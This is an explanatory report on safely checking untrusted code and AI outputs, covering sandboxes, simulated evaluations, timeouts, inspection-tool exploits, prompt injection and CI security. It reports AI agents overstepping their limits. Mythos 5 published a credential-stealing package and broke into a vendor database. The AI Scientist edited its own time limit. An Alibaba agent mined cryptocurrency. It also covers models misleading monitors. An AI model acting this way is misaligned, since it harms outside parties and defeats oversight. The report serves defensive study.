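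In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) reviewed 36 academic papers that relied on running malware and found that 71% didn't describe any security precautions. They encourage researchers to consider allowing internet access, because it makes experiments more realistic. They say researchers who allow it should at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline. Researchers should also publish their containment policy, explain how it might have affected the results and, ideally, report any failures.

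AISI's July evaluation would not have met the 2012 guidelines, because the agents had open internet access and nothing diverted their attacks. AISI knew how to do better, since it was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

Even so, GQ's approach would be harder to apply to an AI agent. Malware usually repeats a few kinds of harmful activity, such as sending spam, which researchers can learn to recognise. An agent can invent a new approach during a run, and its harmful actions may use the same sites as its legitimate ones. AISI's agents could have had good reasons to download tools from GitHub, but one of them also attacked a maintainer there. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a system that checks only the destination can't distinguish a download from a malicious post. It would have to decrypt the traffic or give the agent a read-only copy of the site.

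### Faking the outside world

A safer option is to replace every outside service with an imitation. INetSim, a free program for malware analysts, simulates common internet services such as web and email servers on a laboratory network. Such programs give fairly simple replies, which may be enough for malware that only checks whether it is online. They are much less useful for testing an AI agent that reads web pages, writes to colleagues and needs sensible answers.

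Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to supply those answers. When an agent in their system, ToolEmu, asks to delete a file or transfer money, a second model called the emulator writes what the tool would plausibly have returned, based on the tool's description and the history of the task. No tool runs, so the agent can't delete a real file or move real money. A third model reads the record and judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. The emulator also has an adversarial mode, in which it invents circumstances where a careless agent is likely to cause harm.

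The ToolEmu team used 36 imitation tools and 144 test cases. People who checked the results judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. The team also tried to reproduce seven severe failures on a real command line and succeeded with six. These figures don't show how many failures ToolEmu missed, and they come from models that are now several generations old.

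Evaluators now use the same idea to study agents that take hundreds of steps. Petri, a tool released by Anthropic in 2025, has an "auditor" model that sets up a scenario and simulates everything the tested model interacts with. Järviniemi and colleagues used AISI's version of Petri to create 100 simulated hacking exercises modelled on the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

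The July incident provides a rough check on these figures. In the real evaluation, Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The simulation put the two models in the same order, but its rates were more than twice as high, even though it counted only the most serious kind of action. Higher rates were to be expected because each simulated exercise began with a history of failed attempts, which gave the model more reason to attack. The simulation was better at showing which models were prone to this behaviour than at predicting how often it would happen.

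Two simulations of similar events can also disagree widely. In Anthropic's simulation of these incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In AISI's, the rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were at or below 1%. Anthropic counted a broader range of actions, such as inventing a false identity, and its auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

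The auditor also has to decide how difficult the simulated world is. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete their attacks in AISI's exercises, the main reason each stated was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Their scores therefore depend partly on how many obstacles the auditor happened to invent. Opus 5 more often reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, and that reasoning is more likely to carry over to situations where the attack is easier.

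The tested model may not believe the simulation is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for every other model. Messages from simulated people can reveal the simulation because they sound like the language model that wrote them. If a model attacks a target it correctly believes is fake, it is hard to know what it would do to a real one. In Anthropic's imitation, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake.

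Simulated training may encourage models to mistake real systems for simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on an imitation website and justified it by correctly noting that the site was not real. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, which would make them more dangerous when they are connected to a real system.

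## How can an output exhaust the system that tests it?

A program can disrupt a checker by overloading the machine it runs on, without contacting anyone outside. This usually does less damage than a break-in, but it is much easier to cause and often happens by accident. It can also leave other outputs with a wrong verdict or no verdict.

### What a run uses up

Every run takes processor time and memory, and it may also fill the disk, flood the network or start more processes (running programs) than the operating system can handle. Runs that involve an AI agent or AI grader also use paid services, and the bill can be hard to predict. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0 and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Human attention is also limited, and Anthropic's wider search of its records flagged far more transcripts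 than its staff could have read.

A checker needs a separate limit for each resource that an output can exhaust. A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time but still occupies its runner, so a limit on processor time won't stop it. A program can also start other programs that keep running after the checker has stopped the original.

The one limit every checker needs is a cutoff, or limit on total running time, because the halting problem makes it impossible to determine in general whether a program will ever finish.

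### What a timeout means

A timeout shows only that the program did not finish within the limit on that machine, under its load at the time. The program may be stuck in an endless loop or a second away from the right answer. If speed was a requirement, the program has failed; otherwise, the timeout does not show whether it is correct.

Graders often treat a program that runs out of time as if it had given a wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a sample grader that gives zero in both cases, with a time limit of three seconds. This is a reasonable shortcut in training, where one mislabelled attempt among thousands probably matters little, but it also teaches the model to avoid correct solutions that are slow.

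*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which software tries to prove that the model's programs are correct. One proof tool gets 30 seconds, and another gets 90 because it takes longer to start up and translate the program. A timeout is reported to the model as a failure to verify, which is accurate because the tool can run out of time on a correct program.

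A time limit can also depend on the task. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), each program gets three times as long as a known correct solution took, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. A task whose known solution takes 6 seconds has an 18-second limit. This gives many correct but somewhat slow programs time to finish. However, it requires a known solution, and many tasks that evaluators now give to agents don't have one.

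Busy machines make timeouts less reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for writing fast programs. Only about 7% of its speed tests took more than a second, so a delay of a fraction of a second, caused by other work on the same machine, could change the reward. The project compared running the tests on the training machines with running them on a separate service that limits each test to 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds. Without such limits, a program that uses too much of a shared machine's resources can lower the scores of other programs running on it.

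### The cost of waiting

Suppose a checker has 100 runners and each output takes 20 seconds to test. The system can check 100 ÷ 20 = 5 outputs a second. Now suppose that 5% of the outputs never finish and run until the checker stops them at 600 seconds. The average time per output becomes

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 600 = 49 seconds,

and the system can check only about 2 outputs a second. The 5% that never finish take up 61% of the runners' time. If new outputs still arrive at 5 a second, the queue grows by more than 10,000 an hour, and the checker would need 245 runners to keep up.

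With a 60-second limit, the average falls to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22 seconds, and the system can check about 4.5 outputs a second. Ten more runners would bring the rate back to 5. But this calculation assumes that every output either takes 20 seconds or never finishes. Some real outputs need two or three minutes to produce a correct answer, and the shorter limit rejects all of them.

The checker can measure this loss by rerunning a random tenth of the timed-out outputs with the 600-second limit. At 5 outputs a second, the reruns would occupy at most 15 runners. Rerunning all the timed-out outputs could occupy 150 runners, more than the original system had.

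Choosing a time limit is harder for AI agents because their legitimate work can take hours. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never hit the limit. This helps keep the scores accurate, but 100 stuck agents could block 100 runners for the full eight hours.

### How limits change the score

Memory limits can also affect verdicts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings, with the same model and tasks each time. Under the strictest setting, the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting and 0.5% with no cap, and the model scored 6 percentage points higher without the cap.

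Most of that gain came from letting the model use heavier methods, not from rescuing runs that the system had killed by mistake. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount cut the errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the rescued runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the model could now do things like install large software libraries where a leaner solution would also have worked.

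Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by about 1.5 points. So a checker who tightens memory limits to protect its machines may also change the test, by an amount that depends on the tasks. Anthropic recommends setting and publishing two figures for each task: the memory a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system kills it.

### Malware that waits for the cutoff

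A sandbox can run a program for only a limited time, and malware authors have long exploited this. In *The Power of Procrastination*, Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel (2011) studied stalling code, which keeps a program busy until the sandbox stops monitoring it, then starts the harmful part. By their definition, stalling code runs much more slowly in the sandbox than on an ordinary computer. A long delay on the victim's computer would be risky for the attacker because the user might notice the program or restart the machine.

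One sample ran a loop about 15 million times, making the same trivial request to Windows twice on each pass. This took milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers' sandbox normally stopped after four minutes, but they estimated that the loop would take about ten hours there because the sandbox recorded the details of every request.

Kolbitsch and colleagues built a tool called Hasten that detects programs making little progress. It finds the loop responsible and stops recording it in detail. If that isn't enough, it forces the program out of the loop. They tried Hasten on 29,102 samples that were still running at the four-minute limit. About a third made too little progress at some point, but Hasten revealed new behaviour in only 1,552 samples, or 5% of the total. The figure was 11% by a looser measure that ignores random variation between runs.

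Many of the slow programs were probably not written to evade anything. Some mostly waited. The researchers call slow but genuine work, such as decrypting a large file, "accidental stalling code". The clearest sign of intent was a loop with no apparent purpose, and 543 of the 1,552 programs made one of two pointless requests more than 5,000 times.

Ten years later, Küchler and colleagues found that the simplest kind of stalling, in which a program just sleeps, made a notable difference in only about 3% of samples. Four of the 32 commercial sandboxes they probed already shortened such sleeps. So only a minority of programs use stalling, but a checker that treats every timeout as a clean result will pass all of them.

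### Small files that expand

Some files can exhaust a checker that never runs them. Virus scanners unpack compressed archives to look inside, and a small archive called a decompression bomb can unpack into an enormous amount of data. In *Multiple vendor implementations of file scanning utilities vulnerable to DoS* (2002), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that some scanners unpacked archives without checking whether they had enough memory, and then crashed. The ZIP format could shrink data by a factor of up to 1,000, and putting archives inside archives could shrink it much further. Because mail servers often scanned attachments, one email could disrupt mail for everyone using the server. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution at the time.

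Scanners now limit the work they do on each file, much as sandboxes use cutoffs. By default, the free scanner ClamAV spends at most two minutes on a file, examines up to 400 MB of data, and opens archives nested up to 17 deep. The *clamd.conf* manual, which documents these settings, warns that removing the time limit could let certain files lock up the scanner. A grader that opens AI-written files needs similar limits, even if it never runs the files.

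### Mining on other people's machines

Exhausting a checker can also be profitable. Cryptocurrency mining earns coins for doing huge numbers of calculations, and it is most profitable when someone else pays for the computers. CI services run whatever code a project contains, and many once did so for free. By 2021, miners were abusing at least ten cloud services, most of them CI providers, according to The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*. When a free allowance ran out, the miners registered another account.

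Some miners didn't need their own allowance. GitHub (2021) reported that they were submitting pull requests to other people's projects so that those projects' CI jobs would run the mining code. Sourcehut, a small provider, told its customers that miners were causing long build queues, and an engineer at another provider told The Record that the team was "swamped". GitLab (2021), which hosts code and runs CI, described higher costs, intermittent slowdowns and staff working around the clock.

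The providers responded by restricting free computing. GitLab required new free users to verify a payment card, and later that year it extended its limits on CI minutes to new public projects. Microsoft stopped granting free CI to open-source projects on its Azure service, while Sourcehut and Travis CI planned to end their free tiers. GitLab acknowledged that it would never fully solve the problem and said it aimed to make abuse harder and more expensive.

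These measures probably reduced the abuse but did not end it. In *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines*, the security company Trend Micro later reported finding more than a thousand code repositories that used GitHub's CI service for mining. Charging small fees doesn't always help either. The engineer who spoke to The Record said some miners paid them because renting the same computers directly cost much more.

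### AI systems that used too much

An early AI case involved the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built to do machine-learning research by itself, from the idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system's code ran with very little sandboxing. In one run, the code relaunched itself, and the number of processes kept growing until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model it was training after every step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

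Both look like ordinary programming mistakes, and limits on processes and storage would have contained them. But in a third case, when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A tested model can change any limit in a file it can edit, so the runner has to enforce the limit from outside.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a more troubling case, which occurred while the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. The company's cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had issued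 the commands responsible.

The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, which raised costs. It had also opened a connection that could have let an outside computer control the server. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. The matching logs are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but they don't show why it issued them. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The first warning came from the firewall. A usage meter alone might not have revealed the mining, since graphics processors in a training cluster are supposed to be busy.

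Agents can also exhaust a service they share, instead of a runner. OpenAI's package service went down late on July 4, a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes the outage to "sustained high-volume agent activity". Its agents had been using the service for more than a week to run commands and pass results to one another. OpenAI doesn't suggest that they meant to bring it down, and the outage cut off the channel they were using to communicate. Limits on each container do little to prevent this, because thousands of agents can each stay within their own limits and still overwhelm a shared service.

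### Accident or attack?

Accidental load can be just as disruptive as an attack. GitHub began planning for ten times its existing capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for thirty times, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026). In August, GitHub's CI service, Actions, had two long outages (GitHub, 2026). One lasted almost 11 hours. It began when a routine update briefly reduced capacity, and recovery was slow because a bug assigned cancelled jobs to runners, which got stuck retrying them while the backlog grew.

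The same limits help against buggy programs and attackers, but only attackers adapt to them. A buggy program that hits a memory limit will hit it again next time, whereas cryptocurrency miners open new accounts and malware authors study how long sandboxes wait. AI agents don't fit neatly into either group. The AI Scientist started runaway processes by accident, but it also tried to extend its own time limit, which was an adaptation even though nobody was attacking anything. People who check AI outputs should therefore plan for adaptation even when they have no reason to suspect an attacker.

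### When the check can't finish

A checker also needs a rule, set in advance, for outputs it could not check. A system that fails open lets them pass, while one that fails closed blocks them and stops the work. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* classifies failing open as a weakness in which an error puts a product into a less secure state than others available to it.

Many products let a file through by default when they can't fully scan it. ClamAV doesn't flag files that exceed its size or nesting limits unless an administrator turns that warning on. Oracle's storage software skips virus scans for files above 1 GB and lets people open them anyway, on the grounds that such files are unlikely to be programs. In contrast, a scanner described in Trend Micro's *Compressed file handling* stops scanning after ten layers of compression and blocks the file.

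Failing open, which means accepting an output when its check doesn't finish, is convenient when large files are nearly always harmless, but it is a poor choice for untrusted code. Whoever writes the code can get past the check by making it time out instead of having to fool it. The same problem can arise in training if a developer discards timed-out attempts instead of scoring them as failures. A model that is about to fail can then avoid a failing score by stalling, and training may reinforce this behavior.

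Failing closed has drawbacks too. During GitHub's other August outage of Actions, which lasted almost three hours, CI jobs and GitHub's AI code reviews failed to start or waited far longer than usual. GitHub had no automatic way to reduce the incoming load when its database came under strain, so engineers had to do it by hand. A team that can't merge an urgent fix during such an outage will be tempted to skip the check, which would make a system designed to fail closed fail open. Quotas for each user or model make this less likely, because a single source of heavy load uses up its own quota before it can block everyone else.

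When a check doesn't finish, evaluators sometimes leave the task out. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a version of SWE-bench because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems could account for up to 4.6 percentage points of a score on the full set, more than the gap between many competing models.

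## How do the tools that inspect code get compromised by it?

A file that takes control of a virus scanner is much worse than an archive that crashes it, because whoever made the file then has everything the scanner had, including its access to other files, its network connections and its credentials.

Attackers have good reasons to target inspection tools. These tools have to examine suspicious input that most other software can refuse. Many start automatically when a file arrives, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to open it. Inspection tools also tend to have a lot of access. An antivirus program has to read and delete files anywhere on a computer, and an AI code reviewer has to read private projects and post comments on them.

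Inspection tools also have to read many file formats, and each format needs a parser, which is code that works out the structure of a file. Suppose a file states that one of its parts is 100 bytes long when the part is really 5,000. A parser that doesn't check the length may set aside 100 bytes of memory and copy in all 5,000, overwriting whatever was stored next to them. Usually the program crashes, but someone who arranges the extra bytes carefully may be able to make it run instructions of their choosing. This can happen even if the tool never executes the file, so static analysis has risks too.

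Sometimes attackers tamper with the inspection tool itself. PyPI (2026), the Python package registry, reported that a compromised security scanner, Trivy, exposed an access token, and that malicious releases of existing packages followed.

### Antivirus engines

Antivirus companies learned about these risks years before anyone used AI to review code. Ormandy (2016), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, published several critical flaws in the engine that Symantec used in its antivirus products. The flaws affected the default settings of software that ran with the highest privileges, and users didn't have to do anything to trigger them. On Windows, some of the vulnerable code ran inside the kernel. Ormandy called many of the flaws "wormable", meaning that an attack could spread between computers by itself.

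Antivirus programs commonly scan files as they arrive, so an unopened email could be enough for an attack. The flaws were in an engine that Symantec's products shared, so they affected all 17 of its enterprise products and eight of its Norton products for consumers and small businesses, according to Fortune (2016). A computer without Symantec's software would have been safe from these attacks, but it would also have lacked the software's protection from ordinary malware. The flaws were therefore a reason to repair the engine and limit its privileges, but only a weak reason to remove it.

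In May 2017, Ormandy and a Project Zero colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, found a comparable flaw in Microsoft's engine, which comes with Windows. Besides searching files for known patterns, the engine runs suspicious JavaScript in its own interpreter to see what the script does, a form of dynamic analysis on the user's computer. A bug in the interpreter could give a script control of the engine, which had full rights over the machine and no sandbox. Microsoft released a fix within days.

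The next year Microsoft made it possible to run its antivirus program, Windows Defender, in a sandbox. Microsoft said this was a response to feedback from the security industry and researchers, and a first for a complete antivirus product. Stevens (2018) explained in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that the engine had high privileges and a lot of code for parsing untrusted files, which meant many potential bugs. With the sandbox, parts of the engine run in a process with few privileges, so an attacker who exploits a bug there is confined to that process.

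Part of the program still needs high privileges to open protected files and delete malware. That part has to treat anything the sandbox returns as untrusted, because an attacker may control the sandboxed process.

The sandbox was off by default at release. The Hacker News (2018) reported that adding it had required fundamental changes and could have slowed the program down. It still appears to be optional eight years later, because Microsoft's current documentation lists requirements to meet "before you enable sandboxing". It isn't clear how many computers use it.

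### A package that scanners installed first

Many package scanners go further than most antivirus programs and install a package to see what it does. In July 2026, this exposed a security company to Claude Mythos 5 during one of the misconfigured Anthropic evaluations.

Mythos 5's task in the exercise was to break into a fictional company. It found a setup guide that told the company's new developers to install a PyPI package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 identified a possible attack, which was to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible, but isn't sure, that the exercise's designers intended this solution. The attack would have harmed nobody on a sealed network with an imitation registry.

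The model reached the real internet at its 30th action and settled on the plan by about its 70th, but it did not publish the package until roughly its 1,400th. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It searched for free numbers, then looked for money to pay for one, including cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

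The package's code ran as soon as a machine installed it. According to the general description in OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, the code collected environment variables, which often hold credentials, and looked for databases it could reach (*MAL-2026-10779*, 2026).

Fifteen real systems ran the code. Anthropic's first account, in July, identified one of them as a security company's scanner. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that were installing new packages in sandboxes to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that vendor's live database.

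The model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package. When the scanners began installing the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. It kept working after the break-in and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

Accounts differ on how long the package was available. Anthropic says it was up for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked PyPI's public change log and found that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of its publication on July 18. Hakan also counted 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard Python installer. That count is compatible with 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once.

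Either way, the package was gone before many ordinary developers could have come across it. Its name resembled that of a package downloaded about 778,000 times on the same day, so some people might have installed it by mistake if it had stayed up longer. The scanners ran it first because they check new packages soon after release. These early checks help protect everyone else, but they also mean that a security vendor may be the first to run malware that nobody knows anything about yet.

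### Which safeguards were missing?

The malicious code read a credential it could access and sent it out over an open connection. Nothing in the public account suggests that it escaped a sandbox. Anthropic has not named the vendor, so outsiders can only infer what its scanner lacked, but the sequence of events points to four safeguards. Any one of the first three would probably have kept the model out of the database.

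The clearest problem is that the scanner had a useful credential where untrusted code could read it. A scanner needs some way to report its findings, but a separate program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and collect the results, so the package under inspection never runs alongside the credential.

The sandbox also let the code send the stolen credential to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. Scanners can legitimately allow connections, because the addresses a package contacts are important evidence about it. But this one could have recorded the attempt and diverted the data to an imitation server, as the GQ malware farm did with spam.

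The credential was also too powerful, because it worked for someone outside the company and opened a live database. If it had worked only from the scanner's network address, or had only let the scanner add new results, the model would have gained very little by stealing it.

Finally, the company did not detect the intrusion. A scanner should use its credential in a predictable pattern, so use from an unfamiliar place shortly after the scanner had installed an unknown package would have been a strong warning. An alert might have come too late to prevent the first access, but it could have shortened the intrusion.

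Anthropic's July and September accounts point to slightly different explanations. In July, it believed the scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install, which would be an odd assumption for a malware scanner. In September, it said the vendors used sandboxes. Both could be true if the vendor had a sandbox but was careless about what it left inside, in which case the isolation might have worked as designed and still not have helped.

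The other 14 systems also ran the code, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them gave up credentials. These safeguards are therefore probably common among vendors that scan packages, although some of the 14 may have had nothing worth stealing. But a package on a public registry reaches every scanner that monitors the registry, so its author can steal credentials even if only one of those scanners is badly configured.

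Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise, also lacked safeguards. The missing safeguards Anthropic mentions are careful checks of every path to the internet before the evaluation and real-time monitoring of its logs. Monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since the model took more than 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and publishing the package. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

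### How a static tool came to run code

Operators expect installing a package to run code, but some tools also run code when operators expect them only to read it. Outside researchers gained access to a large AI code-review service through one such tool.

CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, using language models and dozens of conventional static analysis tools. In January 2025, researchers from the security company Kudelski Security got one of these tools to run the researchers' code on CodeRabbit's production servers. Amiet (2025) published the details in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* that August, after the company had fixed the problem.

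The tool was Rubocop, which checks programs written in Ruby. Rules differ between projects, so Rubocop takes its settings from a configuration file, and CodeRabbit used the file it found in the project under review. The configuration file can also name extensions, which are pieces of code that add new checks, and Rubocop loads an extension by running it. If the configuration file and the extension both come from the project under review, the project's author can decide what code Rubocop runs.

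This feature is convenient and well documented, and many other development tools have something similar. Some use configuration files that are themselves programs. A "static" tool doesn't run the code it analyses, but it may still run instructions in the settings that come with that code.

A service could reduce the danger by ignoring configuration in a pull request and using only settings that the project's owner has already approved. This would help against a stranger who submits a change to someone else's project. It would not have protected CodeRabbit, because the researchers owned the project they used to attack the service. They had signed up for a free trial and submitted the change to their own private repository.

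CodeRabbit had a sandbox for its tools, but Rubocop was running outside it, so the researchers' code could read the server's environment variables. These contained a database password, keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub.

The last of these, the key to CodeRabbit's GitHub app, was the most dangerous. Customers had given the app permission to read and write their code, and anyone with the key could act as the app. An attacker could have copied private projects, altered code, or replaced a project's official downloads with malware. GitHub's access tokens for the app expired within 10 minutes, but someone with the key could make new ones indefinitely.

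Amiet's title refers to write access to a million repositories. That number comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes projects on other platforms, so the GitHub key alone may have given access to fewer. The researchers tested the key on only a few installations to avoid disrupting the service. But the app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository, so the exposure was very large even if the million figure is too high.

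CodeRabbit's AI reviewer correctly warned in a comment that the pull request carried a critical security risk, while the service ran the code anyway. The warning had no effect on what Rubocop did, and it would have come too late to keep the credentials secret.

### CodeRabbit's repairs

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes how the company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within 12 hours. An audit found no other service running outside the sandbox. CodeRabbit then added automatic checks that stop anyone from deploying a tool outside it.

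The company found no evidence that customer data had been accessed or that anyone besides the researchers had got in. It didn't say in its statement how long Rubocop had been running outside the sandbox, so it is hard to know how far back its search needed to go.

The automatic checks were probably the most important repair to the sandboxing. CodeRabbit already had a rule that tools should run in isolation, but nobody had confirmed that this one did. Amazon had a similar problem with the sandboxes labeled as having no network access. Manual audits can find such gaps, but a new tool or a rushed update can reopen them.

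Amiet thinks that trying to stop every tool from running arbitrary code is probably hopeless, because CodeRabbit supports dozens of tools and any update could add a new way to run it. It is safer to assume that untrusted code will run, and to give each tool an isolated environment with no credentials and as little network access as possible.

CodeRabbit has adopted much of this advice. According to its *Our security posture* (2025), each review runs in its own container, with a short-lived token for the repository under review and no other credentials. The container cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal services, but tools can still connect to the internet when they need to.

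The company overstates when it says an attacker who took over a sandbox would find "nothing of value". The sandbox still contains the customer's code and a token for the repository, and it may have a connection the attacker could use to send them out. Still, the new design should limit an attacker to one customer's project for a short time, whereas the old key potentially exposed every customer.

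Other companies' AI review tools have had similar flaws. According to Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, the company fixed a flaw that could have let outsiders run code and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. In August 2025, Amiet wrote that some other vendors had never replied to vulnerability reports and that their products were still vulnerable.

### Reviewers that can take orders

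Even without tools like Rubocop, an AI reviewer is vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection, which doesn't affect conventional scanners. A language model receives its instructions and the code it reviews as one stretch of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may follow a comment in the code that reads like an instruction.

People and AI agents have both tried it on real projects. Mythos 5 made one attempt when it planted a bug report in AISI's July incident. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, cites an earlier case in which the maintainer of a Java testing tool added undisclosed instructions for AI agents to delete work. Anthropic's Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but other agents did not.

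The harm depends on what the reviewing model can do. Any compromised reviewer may return the wrong verdict, and one that can also run commands, edit files or use credentials may take harmful actions on the attacker's behalf. Many reviewers, including OpenAI's, have these abilities because they are useful.

In 2026 the AI Now Institute found that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could end up running malicious code on a user's machine when the user asked them to check untrusted software for security problems.

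A sandbox without valuable credentials would limit the damage from such an attack, as it would have at CodeRabbit, but it would not prevent the model from being misled. A programmer can fix a faulty parser by adding the missing check, but prompt injection has no comparable fix because the same request can be worded in endless ways, some of which look like ordinary documentation. Training can make a model harder to fool, but a developer can't show that it will resist every wording.

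Having a second model approve the first one's actions helps, but the second model can be misled too. After its incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them, and its new live monitors reliably did. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode would have blocked two of them. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built some of the monitors after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

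Another new set of monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the malicious package. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to evade oversight, so its reasoning seems to have misled the monitor unintentionally. A model trying to mislead its monitor could probably write something more convincing.

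One response is to show the monitor only the agent's actions, so that the agent's arguments can't mislead it. But the monitor would then also miss explicit admissions, like those OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning while they attacked Hugging Face.

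## What has continuous integration learned from running strangers' code?

Public software projects ran strangers' code long before AI evaluators faced the same problem. Anyone with a GitHub account can make a copy of a public project (a fork), change it, and open a pull request. Continuous integration (CI) then builds the changed project and runs its tests, often before a maintainer has read any of it. Maintainers accept this because many are volunteers, and a test run can show within minutes that a change breaks something.

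CI also runs jobs that need credentials, such as publishing releases and labelling pull requests. Most of the serious failures have happened because a job with credentials ran code that a stranger could influence.

### Two triggers that look alike

A GitHub project keeps its CI instructions in files called workflows, each of which names a trigger, the event that starts it. Two triggers respond to pull requests. With one of them, `pull_request`, a stranger who opens a pull request controls the whole run, because they can edit even the workflow file, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. GitHub therefore gives the job a read-only token and withholds the project's other credentials. Some runs must also wait for a maintainer's approval, to prevent people from abusing the computers for purposes such as cryptocurrency mining.

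With the `pull_request_target` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow from the project's own main branch. The job can use the project's stored credentials and a token that can change the project. This is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code, and GitHub designed the trigger for tasks that don't run the submitted change.

A maintainer may want to test a stranger's change with a credential, for instance because the tests need packages from a private registry. The maintainer then adds a line that fetches the pull request to the privileged workflow. Fetching the code is harmless by itself, but the next step usually builds or tests it, and the build follows instructions in files that the stranger may have edited. The stranger's code then runs with the project's credentials.

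Security researchers call this attack a "pwn request", after "pwn", gamers' slang for taking something over. Fiedler and Larson describe several projects that attackers compromised through this kind of fault in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (2026). They write that the maintainers "weren't careless", since the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by a single line.

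The fault is common enough to support that view. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) found dangerous workflow triggers in 7,025 code repositories behind PyPI packages. This is an upper bound on how many an attacker could exploit, because the count is based on workflow files alone and a project's other settings may block an attack. But according to OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, a workflow that doesn't specify its permissions gets full write access by default in projects created before February 2023.

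### Splitting the job in two

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in open-source software, found one in marimo, a notebook program for Python. When someone commented on a pull request with a particular phrase, a workflow fetched the proposed code and built it for a test release. A stranger could open a pull request and trigger the build by writing the comment themselves. According to the lab, the build had write access to almost everything in the project, and the stranger's code could also have stolen a token for npm. The lab's advisory doesn't report an actual attack.

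The fix is to split the workflow in two. The first workflow builds and tests the submitted code without credentials, then saves the result. The second has credentials and uses the saved result for tasks that need them, such as posting a comment, but never runs the submitted code.

GitHub Security Lab recommends this for projects that have to test changes from anyone. Other projects can limit privileged workflows to their own members by checking each author's current permissions. The Lab warns against keeping a fixed list of usernames, because people lose their permissions and an attacker may be able to claim an abandoned name.

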